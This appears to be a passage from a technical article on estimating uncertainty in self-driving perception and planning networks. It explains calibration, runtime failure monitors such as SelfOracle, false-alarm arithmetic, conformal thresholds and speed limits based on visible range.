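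A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design that engineers train separately, starting from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network. Dropout means switching off a random selection of neurons, which engineers normally do only during training. If they leave it on while the car drives and process each image many times, every pass uses a slightly different network. In both cases, $N$ predictions with means $\mu_n$ and variances $\sigma_n^2$ combine into

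$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mu_n, \qquad \sigma^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sigma_n^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (\mu_n - \mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose five networks output steering angles of 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 degrees. The mean is 2.4 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.37. In another scene they output −8, 3, 12, 1 and 6 degrees, with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 6.6. A car that received only the mean would steer almost the same way in both scenes. In the second scene, the extreme angles could be swerves to either side of an obstacle, and the mean would take the car almost straight at it.

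Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) measured the time and memory that ensembles and dropout need with a small steering network on a desktop processor, in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and one of 50 took 17.7 milliseconds and used 1.37 gigabytes of memory. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128, but needed only 635 megabytes. Each network was about 4.7 megabytes, so these figures are a poor guide to large models. At two bytes per parameter, five copies of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1 would need 100 gigabytes for the weights alone.

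Dropout also requires choosing how many neurons to switch off, which affects the size of the spread. Grewal and colleagues discarded networks with dropout rates above 0.40 because those networks could not complete a lap. An ensemble's main weakness is that its members share their training data, so gaps in that data can lead them to make the same errors. If the data includes no overturned lorries, all five members may mistake the roof of one for empty sky, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

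### Splitting the entropy

For a choice between classes, such as "lane clear" and "lane blocked", the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit, when both have half. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the ensemble's probabilities, its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

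The term $I$ is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. It measures how much you would learn about the answer by finding out which network produced it, and it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

In thick fog, all five networks might give a 50 per cent probability that the lane is blocked. The total entropy is 1 bit and each network's entropy is also 1 bit, so $I$ is zero. Faced with an unfamiliar object, the five might give 99, 99, 1, 1 and 50 per cent. The average probability is still 50 per cent and the total entropy still 1 bit, but the networks' entropies average only 0.26 bits, so $I$ is 0.74 bits. More training data could help in the second case but not in the first. A single ordinary network would have given only one of these five answers, four of which look confident.

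The split depends on the networks differing enough to disagree. If all five give a 1 per cent probability that the lane is blocked, both terms are close to zero even when a lorry is blocking it.

### Counting evidence and measuring distance

Evidential networks try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. In the version that Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and

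$$S = \sum_k (e_k + 1), \qquad p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

where $u$ is the share of belief that no evidence supports. With no evidence for either "clear" or "blocked", both probabilities are 50 per cent and $u$ is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are the same but $u$ is only 0.02. The first case is ignorance and the second is conflicting evidence. The weakness is that the network learns how much evidence to output from familiar data, and nothing in that training forces the amount to be low for an object it has never met.

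Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a related design that can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "medium or hard left turn", without choosing between them. Their network sorted camera images from a driverless racing car into seven track shapes. It classified 75.5 per cent of 184 test images correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for a plain network and 56.5 per cent for a Bayesian one. The entropy of their network's predictions, a measure of uncertainty with a maximum of 2.81 bits for seven classes, averaged 0.61 bits on correctly classified straights and 2.45 bits on hard right turns misclassified as medium ones. On 268 confusing images with fallen or randomly placed cones, its entropy was clearly higher than on ordinary images, while the plain network was generally confident. The test set is small, though, and the confusing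 images came from the same kind of track.

Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training data. Engineers record the network's internal features for objects it detected correctly in training, then fit a probability density $q$ to them. With a single Gaussian of mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the log-density of a new feature vector $z$ is

$$\log q(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-m) + \text{constant}$$

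so it falls with the squared distance from the training data, scaled by how much the features normally vary. Beemelmanns and colleagues use more flexible densities over 256 features. A mixture of Gaussians took 0.58 milliseconds for a batch of 300 on a data-centre graphics processor, and a neural density model took 8.99 milliseconds for slightly better results.

Distance can be high when the output is correct, as with a brightly painted but recognisable lorry. It can also be low when the output is wrong, if the network's features for an overturned lorry resemble those for something common. A score attached to detections also provides no information about objects the detector missed.

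### Checking whether the numbers mean anything

An estimate is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all detections with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be real. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculate

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

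where acc is the share that was right and conf the average confidence. Suppose a detector reports 200 objects at 90 per cent confidence, of which 150 are real, and 800 at 60 per cent, of which 480 are real. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second is exact, so the error is $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ points.

For distances and angles, testers check intervals instead. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the estimate in 68 per cent of cases and within two in 95 per cent. Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the gap between predicted and actual coverage for the box positions of their camera detector, averaged over all interval widths. The gap was 4.4 points when the detector predicted its own variance, 28.9 for a six-network ensemble and 35.9 for dropout. The ensemble and dropout did worse partly because each pass produces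 its own list of boxes, and the software has to work out which boxes describe the same object. Where traffic cones stood close together, it merged neighbouring ones. Good results for ensembles on a single steering angle therefore don't necessarily carry over to a crowded object list.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Testers measure the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than chance.

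Engineers can correct poor calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and a $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps raw confidence to corrected confidence. Both methods learn the correction from held-out examples, so they work best on data that resembles those examples.

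### What happens under noise and in new places

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty estimation methods on increasingly perturbed images. Calibration got worse for all the methods as the perturbations became more severe, and temperature scaling, which did well on clean images, lost much of its benefit. Deep ensembles held up best overall, and about five members were often enough.

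The 2026 results for driving follow the same pattern. Beemelmanns and colleagues corrected two detectors on ordinary recordings, separately for each class of object, and tested them under ten camera and lidar perturbations at three severities. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

| Detector and correction | Ordinary data | Perturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, none | 8.6 | 13.0 |
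| Camera, isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Camera, isotonic with feature density | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, none | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Lidar, isotonic regression | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Lidar, isotonic with feature density | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Under perturbation, these versions of the standard corrections still removed 43 per cent of the camera detector's error and 69 per cent of the lidar detector's, so Beemelmanns and colleagues are too harsh in writing that the corrections end up close to the uncorrected detector. But the remaining error was more than twice as large as on ordinary data for one detector and almost four times as large for the other. Their own method, which uses feature density to lower confidence when the features look unfamiliar, helped only slightly under perturbation. It helped more when they trained and corrected the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error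 fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points. Feature density may therefore be more useful for new scenes than for damaged sensor data.

Noise injection can directly test any uncertainty estimator. Testers perturb the same scenes at increasing severity and record the model's error and estimated uncertainty at each level. If the error grows and the uncertainty doesn't, the estimate is useless for that perturbation. Testers should also compare error and uncertainty frame by frame, because an estimator that only measured image quality would also give higher uncertainty on average as severity increased. Its uncertainty would rise as much for dirt in an empty corner of the image as for dirt over a pedestrian.

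An uncertainty estimate that works under mild noise can fail under severe noise. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports Brier scores for an ensemble and dropout on small photographs of ten kinds of object with added Gaussian noise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. At severity 1, the ensemble scored 0.22 and dropout 0.24. At severity 5, where their accuracy fell to 16 and 17 per cent, they scored 1.05 and 1.01. Giving each class a probability of 10 per cent for every image would have scored better, at 0.90.

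The check has to cover several kinds of perturbation, because an estimate that works for one kind can fail for another. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied 12 kinds at five severities to ten driving clips and tested a separate network that rates the health of the camera image. The network's ratings followed severity well for underexposure (a correlation of 0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but not for defocus blur (0.12), compression (0.09) or sensor noise (−0.16).

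In simulated runs in rain and at night, Vassilev and colleagues found that their recognition networks disagreed widely. Confidence also tended to rise in sudden bursts rather than steadily as the car approached an object. A planner that waits for the networks to agree may be too late to brake gently.

### Carrying uncertainty into the plan

Most planners receive a single best guess of the road. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, give theirs a top-down map with an uncertainty for every pixel. For each pixel, the network predicts a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every class, such as road or pavement. The software draws random scores from that distribution, converts each draw to probabilities and averages them. It adds up the drivable classes to get $p$, calculates the two-class entropy $H$ of $p$, and sets

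$$S_{\text{safe}} = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H$$

Each candidate path's score is the lowest $S_{\text{safe}}$ along its length, and this score determines how likely the planner is to choose the path. The software discards any path that crosses a non-drivable pixel.

Suppose the scores favour "drivable" by 2, which gives $p = 0.88$ and a safety score of 0.68 if there is no spread. If the difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average $p$ falls to about 0.72 and the safety score to 0.53, close to the neutral value of 0.5. Since $H$ depends only on $p$, the map can't distinguish a pixel that is barely visible to the camera from one that is clearly visible but looks half like road.

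On a set of difficult and safety-critical NAVSIM scenes, the planner scored 59.7 on the benchmark's extended version of PDMS without the map, 66.6 with the map, and 69.2 with both the map and its uncertainty. Most of the gain came from the map. Ryu and colleagues model only aleatoric uncertainty, so if a lorry were confidently misclassified as open road, the uncertainty estimate would not flag the error.

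Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mimir*, attach the uncertainty to a goal point, the place where the car should be in four seconds. One part of the system picks the point from 8,192 candidates, and a small network then adjusts it and predicts its uncertainty. For each coordinate, with true value $v$ and predicted value $\mu$, the loss is

$$L = \log(2b) + \frac{|v-\mu|}{b}$$

This loss comes from the Laplace distribution and is lowest when the scale $b$ equals the average absolute error. The software turns $b$ into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the map features around the goal point by that weight before passing them to the planner. An unreliable goal should then have less influence on the path, but the network learns the weighting from data, so a larger $b$ is not guaranteed to give a smaller weight.

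On NAVSIM's harder test set, a planner with no goal point scored 28.9. Adding the goal point raised the score to 31.1, and adding Laplace uncertainty raised it to 33.3. Using a Gaussian instead left the score at 31.1 and made training unstable, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its squared penalty on outliers. Part of the gain from the Laplace version may therefore come from the form of its loss.

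Diffusion planners, which turn random noise into a path step by step, offer another estimate. Engineers can generate many paths for the same scene and measure their spread. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a simple rule based on this spread raised the driving score in closed-loop simulation by 1.7 per cent. A wide spread isn't always a sign of danger, because it can also mean there are several good ways to drive.

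### Whether driving VLAs report their confidence reliably

A driving VLA can state its confidence in words, but this is weak evidence of its actual uncertainty. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested a general vision-language model that rated its confidence in its vision and its reasoning from 0 to 10. When the researchers varied the reasoning before the rating, the model's confidence in its vision hardly changed in 64 to 73 per cent of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, that figure rose to between 70 and 79 per cent. A model can thus learn to state the right confidence on average without basing it on the particular case.

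An alternative is to use probabilities from inside the model. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including the driving VLA Alpamayo 1.5, on questions about driving scenes. They added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches to the images. The table shows how glare affected four of the models on 1,117 questions about nuScenes recordings, with all figures in per cent.

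| Model | Accuracy, clean → glare | Calibration error, clean → glare | AUROC, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |

Qwen fails the noise-response check. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent under glare, even though its accuracy fell by almost a third. Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest calibration error in the table, but its AUROC was barely above chance on clean images. Its AUROC stayed between 52 and 61 per cent in every condition, both on these questions and on a second set from French driving theory tests. A method that emphasises the relevant parts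 of the image raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on the clean theory questions by 7.4 points, but its confidence became less reliable.

These tests concern answers to questions, and a model's confidence in its planned path could be better or worse. That confidence is also harder to obtain, because many VLAs generate continuous paths, which don't come with probabilities as words do. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore estimates confidence from the model's internal features. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains a VLA's own confidence estimate on whether its actions succeeded. The resulting estimate separated failures from successes better than several comparison methods, but not clearly better than a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal features. The model also completed fewer of its tasks on average.

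## Turning the estimate into an alarm

A runtime monitor has to turn a number that changes many times a second into a yes-or-no decision. The number can be an uncertainty estimate from the driving model, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, or the output of a separate program that takes only the camera images as input. Engineers usually record the number during ordinary driving, choose a threshold that it rarely exceeds, and have the monitor raise an alarm whenever the number exceeds that threshold on the road.

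### SelfOracle, step by step

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, with a monitor called SelfOracle. It contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on images from simulated driving in sunshine. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is also unlike those used to train the driving model.

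For an image $x$ with $n$ values and its reconstruction $x'$, the error is the mean squared difference. One odd frame seldom affects the driving, so SelfOracle then averages the error over the last $k$ frames:

$$e_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \bar{e}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e_{t-j}$$

The threshold comes from the errors in ordinary driving. Large errors are so rare there that simply counting them gives a poor idea of how often the error would exceed a high threshold. The team therefore fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for quantities that are always positive, and used its tail:

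$$f(e) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\, e^{\,a-1} \exp(-b\,e), \qquad \theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $a$ sets the shape of the curve and $b$ its scale, $F$ is the cumulative distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm rate the engineers will accept. In the paper's example, $a = 15$ and $b = 392$, so the average error is 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent puts the threshold $\theta$ at 0.056, and a rate of 1 per cent puts it at 0.065.

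Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in 72 simulations. Three small driving networks each drove three tracks at up to 30 miles per hour in eight conditions, one normal and seven with changing daylight, rain, snow, fog or a combination. A failure meant crashing or leaving the road. The team divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a prediction only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or roughly four seconds, before the failure.

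| Accepted false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.0% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The share of failures predicted is measured over the 526 windows that preceded a failure, while the false-alarm rates are measured over the much larger number of windows that did not. At the 5 per cent setting in changed conditions, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms were correct.

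An earlier version of *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), reported the 77 per cent figure with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Its results do not support that pairing, and the published version dropped it. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or less, SelfOracle misses almost half of the failures.

Stocco and colleagues also report predictions "up to six seconds in advance". This figure comes from a separate analysis, in which they moved the window farther from the failure and found that performance declined only slightly. They warn that their test conditions may partly explain why the decline was so small. Rain or fog built up smoothly around the track, so the images looked unusual long before anything went wrong. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting bad weather more than an approaching crash.

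### Monitoring the driving model itself

SelfOracle has little evidence of a coming failure when the images look normal and the driving model is at fault. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) is meant to fix this with attention maps, which show how much the steering command would change if each pixel changed slightly. The software averages the maps from 20 noisy copies of each image, because a single map is erratic. In ordinary driving, the influential pixels lie mostly along the lane edges, but they tend to spread into the background before a failure.

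ThirdEye reduces each map to a single score. The score can be the map's average brightness, the change from the previous map, or the error of an autoencoder trained on ordinary maps. In the best configurations, ThirdEye then takes the highest score in each one-second window and compares it with a Gamma threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms.

The test covered 349 failures. About a third came from weather and darkness, and the rest from driving networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly and ran in sunshine. For the badly trained networks, the version that uses changes between maps predicted almost every failure, while SelfOracle predicted 74 per cent.

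Grewal and colleagues later compared both monitors with dropout and ensembles on 265 failures from the same simulator. The table shows both sets of results, averaged over alarms raised one, two and three seconds before a failure. Recall is the share of failures predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| Monitor | Recall, 2022 test | Precision, 2022 test | Recall, 2024 test | Precision, 2024 test |
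|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 86% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 99% | 44% | 88% | 24% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | – | – | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | – | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | – | – | 94% | 96% |

On a combined score that gives more weight to recall, ThirdEye beat SelfOracle 85 to 57 in 2022 but lost 66 to 75 in 2024. Different settings probably explain much of the reversal. In 2022, both monitors used the 5 per cent threshold, while in 2024 each used the threshold that worked best for it on the test failures, which was 1 per cent for SelfOracle. The researchers also matched the windows to each recording's actual frame rate in 2024. A ranking that depends this much on thresholds and windows is a weak basis for choosing a monitor. Speed distinguishes the monitors more clearly, since ThirdEye took about 100 times as long per image as a small ensemble.

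Ensembles did best overall but not in every condition, as Grewal and colleagues state. In extreme weather, the ensemble of five predicted every failure, but its precision was only 42 per cent. SelfOracle had a recall of 95 per cent and a precision of 72 per cent. The ensembles were also tested on existing recordings of other networks driving, so it is unclear how well an ensemble would predict its own mistakes. They may have reacted partly to the unusual view from a car that was already drifting off the road.

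Precision is hard to interpret in both studies because each paper says in one place that the false alarms come from normal runs and in another that precision was measured in abnormal conditions. Grewal and colleagues report that ensembles predicted most failures without any false alarms, but the normal driving consisted of one lap for each of three sets of tests. If those laps contained 300 one-second windows, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

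### Learning from recorded failures

These monitors need no examples of failure, but those in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) are trained on them. BMW's development cars had recorded 2,549 disengagements during six months of test drives around Munich. In a disengagement, the safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second clips from undisturbed driving, and trained networks to tell the two apart.

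One network used the car's speed, steering angle, acceleration and rate of turning, and was 78.8 per cent accurate. Another used the changes between front-camera images and reached 85.1 per cent. A third used the sequence of paths that the car had planned, since a planner in difficulty keeps revising its path, and reached 79.6 per cent. Averaging the three outputs raised the accuracy to 89.1 per cent. The combined monitor recognised over 86 per cent of disengagements seven seconds in advance, with false alarms on less than 15 per cent of the undisturbed clips.

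This evidence is more realistic than laps of an empty simulated track, but the task was easier than monitoring a whole drive. Half of the test clips ended in a disengagement, and half were random samples of ordinary driving. The cars drove more slowly on average before disengagements, and the motion network apparently learned to treat low speed as a sign of trouble. Most of its mistakes were on slow but successful driving and on fast driving that ended in a disengagement. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising difficult places, such as busy junctions, that the car usually gets through without a disengagement. Kuhn also points out that some disengagements have no warning signs, for example when a pedestrian steps into the road.

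Safety drivers also take over early, and many disengagements happen in situations that would have ended harmlessly. A monitor trained on their decisions learns when a cautious person would intervene. That may be what the designers want, but the monitor's 86 per cent figure does not measure the share of accidents it would prevent.

Kuhn describes an earlier experiment that compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separate steering network. Disagreement between the two predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. This method works without access to the main system's internals, but it requires a second system that drives well and makes different mistakes.

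For driving VLAs, the candidate signals are newer and the evidence is weaker. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested changes in Alpamayo R1's explanations as an alarm, but they counted deviations from the model's own plan for the clean image, not failures. A monitor could use the confidence estimates in *VLAConf* and *CalVLA*, both from 2026, but someone still has to choose the threshold and count the false alarms over long stretches of normal driving.

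### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks for danger once a second, raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe seconds and catches 77 per cent of real dangers. This is a better combination of rates than SelfOracle achieved, but it still produces about 36 false alarms an hour. If a real danger occurs once in 1,000 hours, the monitor raises about 36,000 false alarms in that time and, on average, 0.77 true ones.

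In general, if there are $\lambda$ dangers and $n$ judgements per hour, the monitor catches a share $h$ of the dangers and $q$ is its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\lambda h}{\lambda h + nq}$$

With the figures above, that is 0.002 per cent. For half the alarms to be correct, $q$ would have to fall to about one in 4.7 million.

This problem is hard to see in test results because they contain so many failures. In SelfOracle's tests under changed conditions, about one window in 17 preceded a failure. With three-second windows, SelfOracle's 4.6 per cent false-alarm rate in normal conditions would mean about 55 false alarms an hour. The stricter setting would reduce that to about 2.4, while catching 56 per cent of failures. With a 15 per cent false-alarm rate and one judgement a second, Kuhn's monitor would raise 540 false alarms an hour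 on an ordinary drive.

The gap of 36,000 to one is less extreme in practice for two reasons, though neither comes close to eliminating it. First, false alarms come in clusters. Low sun may trigger 30 false judgements in a row, which a passenger would experience as a single event. Second, some alarms that count as false are reasonable, since slowing down in thick fog is sensible even if no crash would have followed.

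### What fewer false alarms cost

Engineers can require an alarm to persist, combine several monitors or match the response to the strength of the signal. The table shows how the first two affect the example monitor, assuming all errors are independent.

| Rule | False alarms per hour | Dangers caught | Cost in warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive judgement | 36 | 77% | None |
| Three positive judgements in a row | 0.004 | 46% | 2 seconds |
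| Two monitors, both positive | 0.36 | 59% | The wait for the slower monitor |
| Two monitors, either positive | 72 | 95% | None |

Persistence is less effective than it looks here because real errors are not independent. If one false judgement makes the next one false with a probability of 90 per cent, as might happen in low sun, the three-in-a-row condition is still met about 29 times an hour. Persistence removes brief glitches but does little about errors caused by lasting conditions.

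During the two-second wait, a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 27 metres, slightly more than its total stopping distance on a dry road. The wait would also cut SelfOracle's four-second margin to two seconds, and the ThirdEye paper cites earlier tests in which three seconds were enough to avoid a failure at this speed.

Averaging the signal has a similar drawback, because it delays the alarm. Kuhn averages the predicted failure probability over three seconds and raises an alarm when the average passes one half. In tests of the motion network, this increased accuracy only from 75.9 to 78.2 per cent, though it made the output much steadier. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes 1.5 seconds to reach one half, during which the car travels 20 metres.

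Requiring two monitors to agree works only if their errors differ. Two camera-based monitors will both react to low sun, so the real false-alarm rate would be between 0.36 and 36 an hour. Kuhn's results support combining different kinds of signal. Adding the planned paths to the camera images raised accuracy from 85.1 to 88.8 per cent, and also adding the car's motion raised it by only another 0.3 points.

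In a graded response, the car slows slightly at a mild signal and stops only at a strong one. SelfOracle's two thresholds could trigger these responses. In normal conditions, the lower threshold would slow the car about 55 times an hour and the higher one would stop it 2.4 times an hour. The car would still slow early, but it would stop later, because a rising error takes time to get from the lower threshold to the higher one. In the tests, about a fifth of the failures triggered only the lower threshold, so slowing slightly would have to be enough in those cases. A car that slows almost once a minute for no visible reason would also soon annoy its passengers and the drivers behind.

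### Thresholds with a guarantee

SelfOracle's threshold is only as good as the Gamma curve. Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Engineers collect $n$ calibration scores from safe driving that the monitor did not train on, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

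as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 scores and an error target of 5 per cent, $k = 200 \times 0.95 = 190$, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

To prove this, we add one new score from safe driving to the 199. If all 200 come from the same conditions, and their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is between 191 and 200, which has a probability of $10/200$, or 5 per cent.

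The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 199 scores in each set, the long-run rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so a rate of 7 per cent would not be surprising. The scores should come from separate drives or well-separated moments, because 199 consecutive frames of the same street provide little more information than one frame.

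To guarantee no more than one false alarm in 1,000 hours at one judgement a second, engineers would need about 3.6 million calibration scores. They could get a threshold for that rate by fitting a Gamma curve to far fewer scores, but only by extrapolating the curve's tail beyond the observed scores.

More importantly, this guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 5 per cent of cases would satisfy it. Engineers can reverse the procedure by calibrating on 199 recorded failures and using the 10th smallest score as the threshold. If a new failure resembles the recorded ones, it then has a 5 per cent chance of scoring too low to trigger the alarm. That figure may not hold for an unfamiliar hazard, such as an overturned lorry.

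Both guarantees depend on that condition, so they lapse under distribution shift. The proof assumes that the new score is equally likely to have any rank, which is not true in fog. If fog raises the scores so that 30 per cent of safe foggy moments exceed the threshold, the false-alarm rate in fog is 30 per cent, regardless of the rate set during calibration. With a Gamma threshold, SelfOracle's false-alarm rate similarly rose from 4.6 to 11.9 per cent when the conditions changed. If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, for instance that rain will be four times as common, they can give the rainy calibration scores more weight. They can't do this for conditions with no calibration scores.

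Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold during use. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the software replaces the fixed target $\varepsilon$ with a working value $\varepsilon_t$, which it updates after every judgement:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded the threshold and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. Each time the threshold is exceeded, $\varepsilon_t$ falls and the threshold rises. Adding up the updates over $T$ judgements gives

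$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \varepsilon\right| \le \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\, 1-\varepsilon_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

This holds however the conditions change. With $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the right-hand side is $191/T$, so at one judgement a second the average is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after about 5.3 hours, and usually is sooner. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so all the errors could still fall in the same foggy half-hour.

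The method suits predictions that the car can soon check, such as where the vehicle ahead will be in one second. If the predictions start to miss, the software widens the range of positions that the planner must allow for. The same adjustment can be harmful for an alarm. When fog raises the scores, the threshold rises too, until only 5 per cent of foggy moments trigger an alarm, whether or not the car can drive safely in fog. To avoid this, the software would have to count only alarms that it knew to be false, but after a car has slowed or stopped, it is often impossible to tell what would have happened if it had kept going.

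### Updating a monitor in service

Engineers can also retrain the monitor on data collected during use. SelfOracle's autoencoder raised many false alarms even in normal conditions, which Stocco and Tonella attribute to scenes that were rare in its training images. They retrained it this way in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*.

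Their software looks for moments when the autoencoder's error is above the threshold but the car is driving well. It judges the driving either by the car's distance from the centre of the road or by the steering network's uncertainty under dropout. It treats such alarms as probably false and retrains the autoencoder on those images, giving more weight to the ones with the highest reconstruction error. The images don't need labels, because an autoencoder's correct output is its input.

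In one of the best configurations, probable false alarms fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 3 after retraining. The monitor also became better at predicting failures in simulated rain. Three seconds ahead, recall rose from 73 to 91 per cent and precision from 70 to 90 per cent. However, the false-alarm tests before and after retraining used the same three tracks in the same sunny conditions, so the improvement may be smaller for a car that regularly drives on new roads.

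Each update also requires work that the experiment did not cover. Stocco and Tonella ask when to retrain, how to replace the old monitor without leaving the car unprotected, and how to test whether the new one still catches what the old one did. If the autoencoder becomes too good at rebuilding unfamiliar images, it will stop raising alarms for conditions that the driving model cannot handle.

The rule for recognising false alarms carries the same risk. A car that drives straight towards an overturned lorry stays in the centre of its lane until impact. If the autoencoder raised an alarm in response to the lorry, the distance rule would class that alarm as probably false and add the images to the training data for normal driving. It would be safer to exclude every image from the last seconds before a crash, an emergency stop or a human takeover, and to have a person review a sample of the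 rest before each update.

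## Slowing down, planning cautiously or switching to a backup controller

A car that has raised an alarm can slow down, choose a more cautious path or switch to a simpler control program, all without human help. Slowing down is the mildest response and disrupts the drive least if the alarm was false.

### Slowing down to match the visible range

A car that can't stop within the distance it can see is going too fast. Let $v$ be its speed, $t_r$ its reaction time, $a$ its braking deceleration and $D$ the visible range. The car covers $v\,t_r$ before the brakes act. Braking then takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. Both distances together have to fit within the visible range:

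$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le -a\,t_r + \sqrt{a^2 t_r^2 + 2aD}$$

If the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 4 m/s² (between the values for wet and dry asphalt in the earlier stopping formula), a range of 60 metres allows a speed of $-2+\sqrt{484} = 20$ m/s, or about 45 miles per hour. A range of 30 metres allows about 13.6 m/s, or 30 miles per hour. Halving the range cuts the speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

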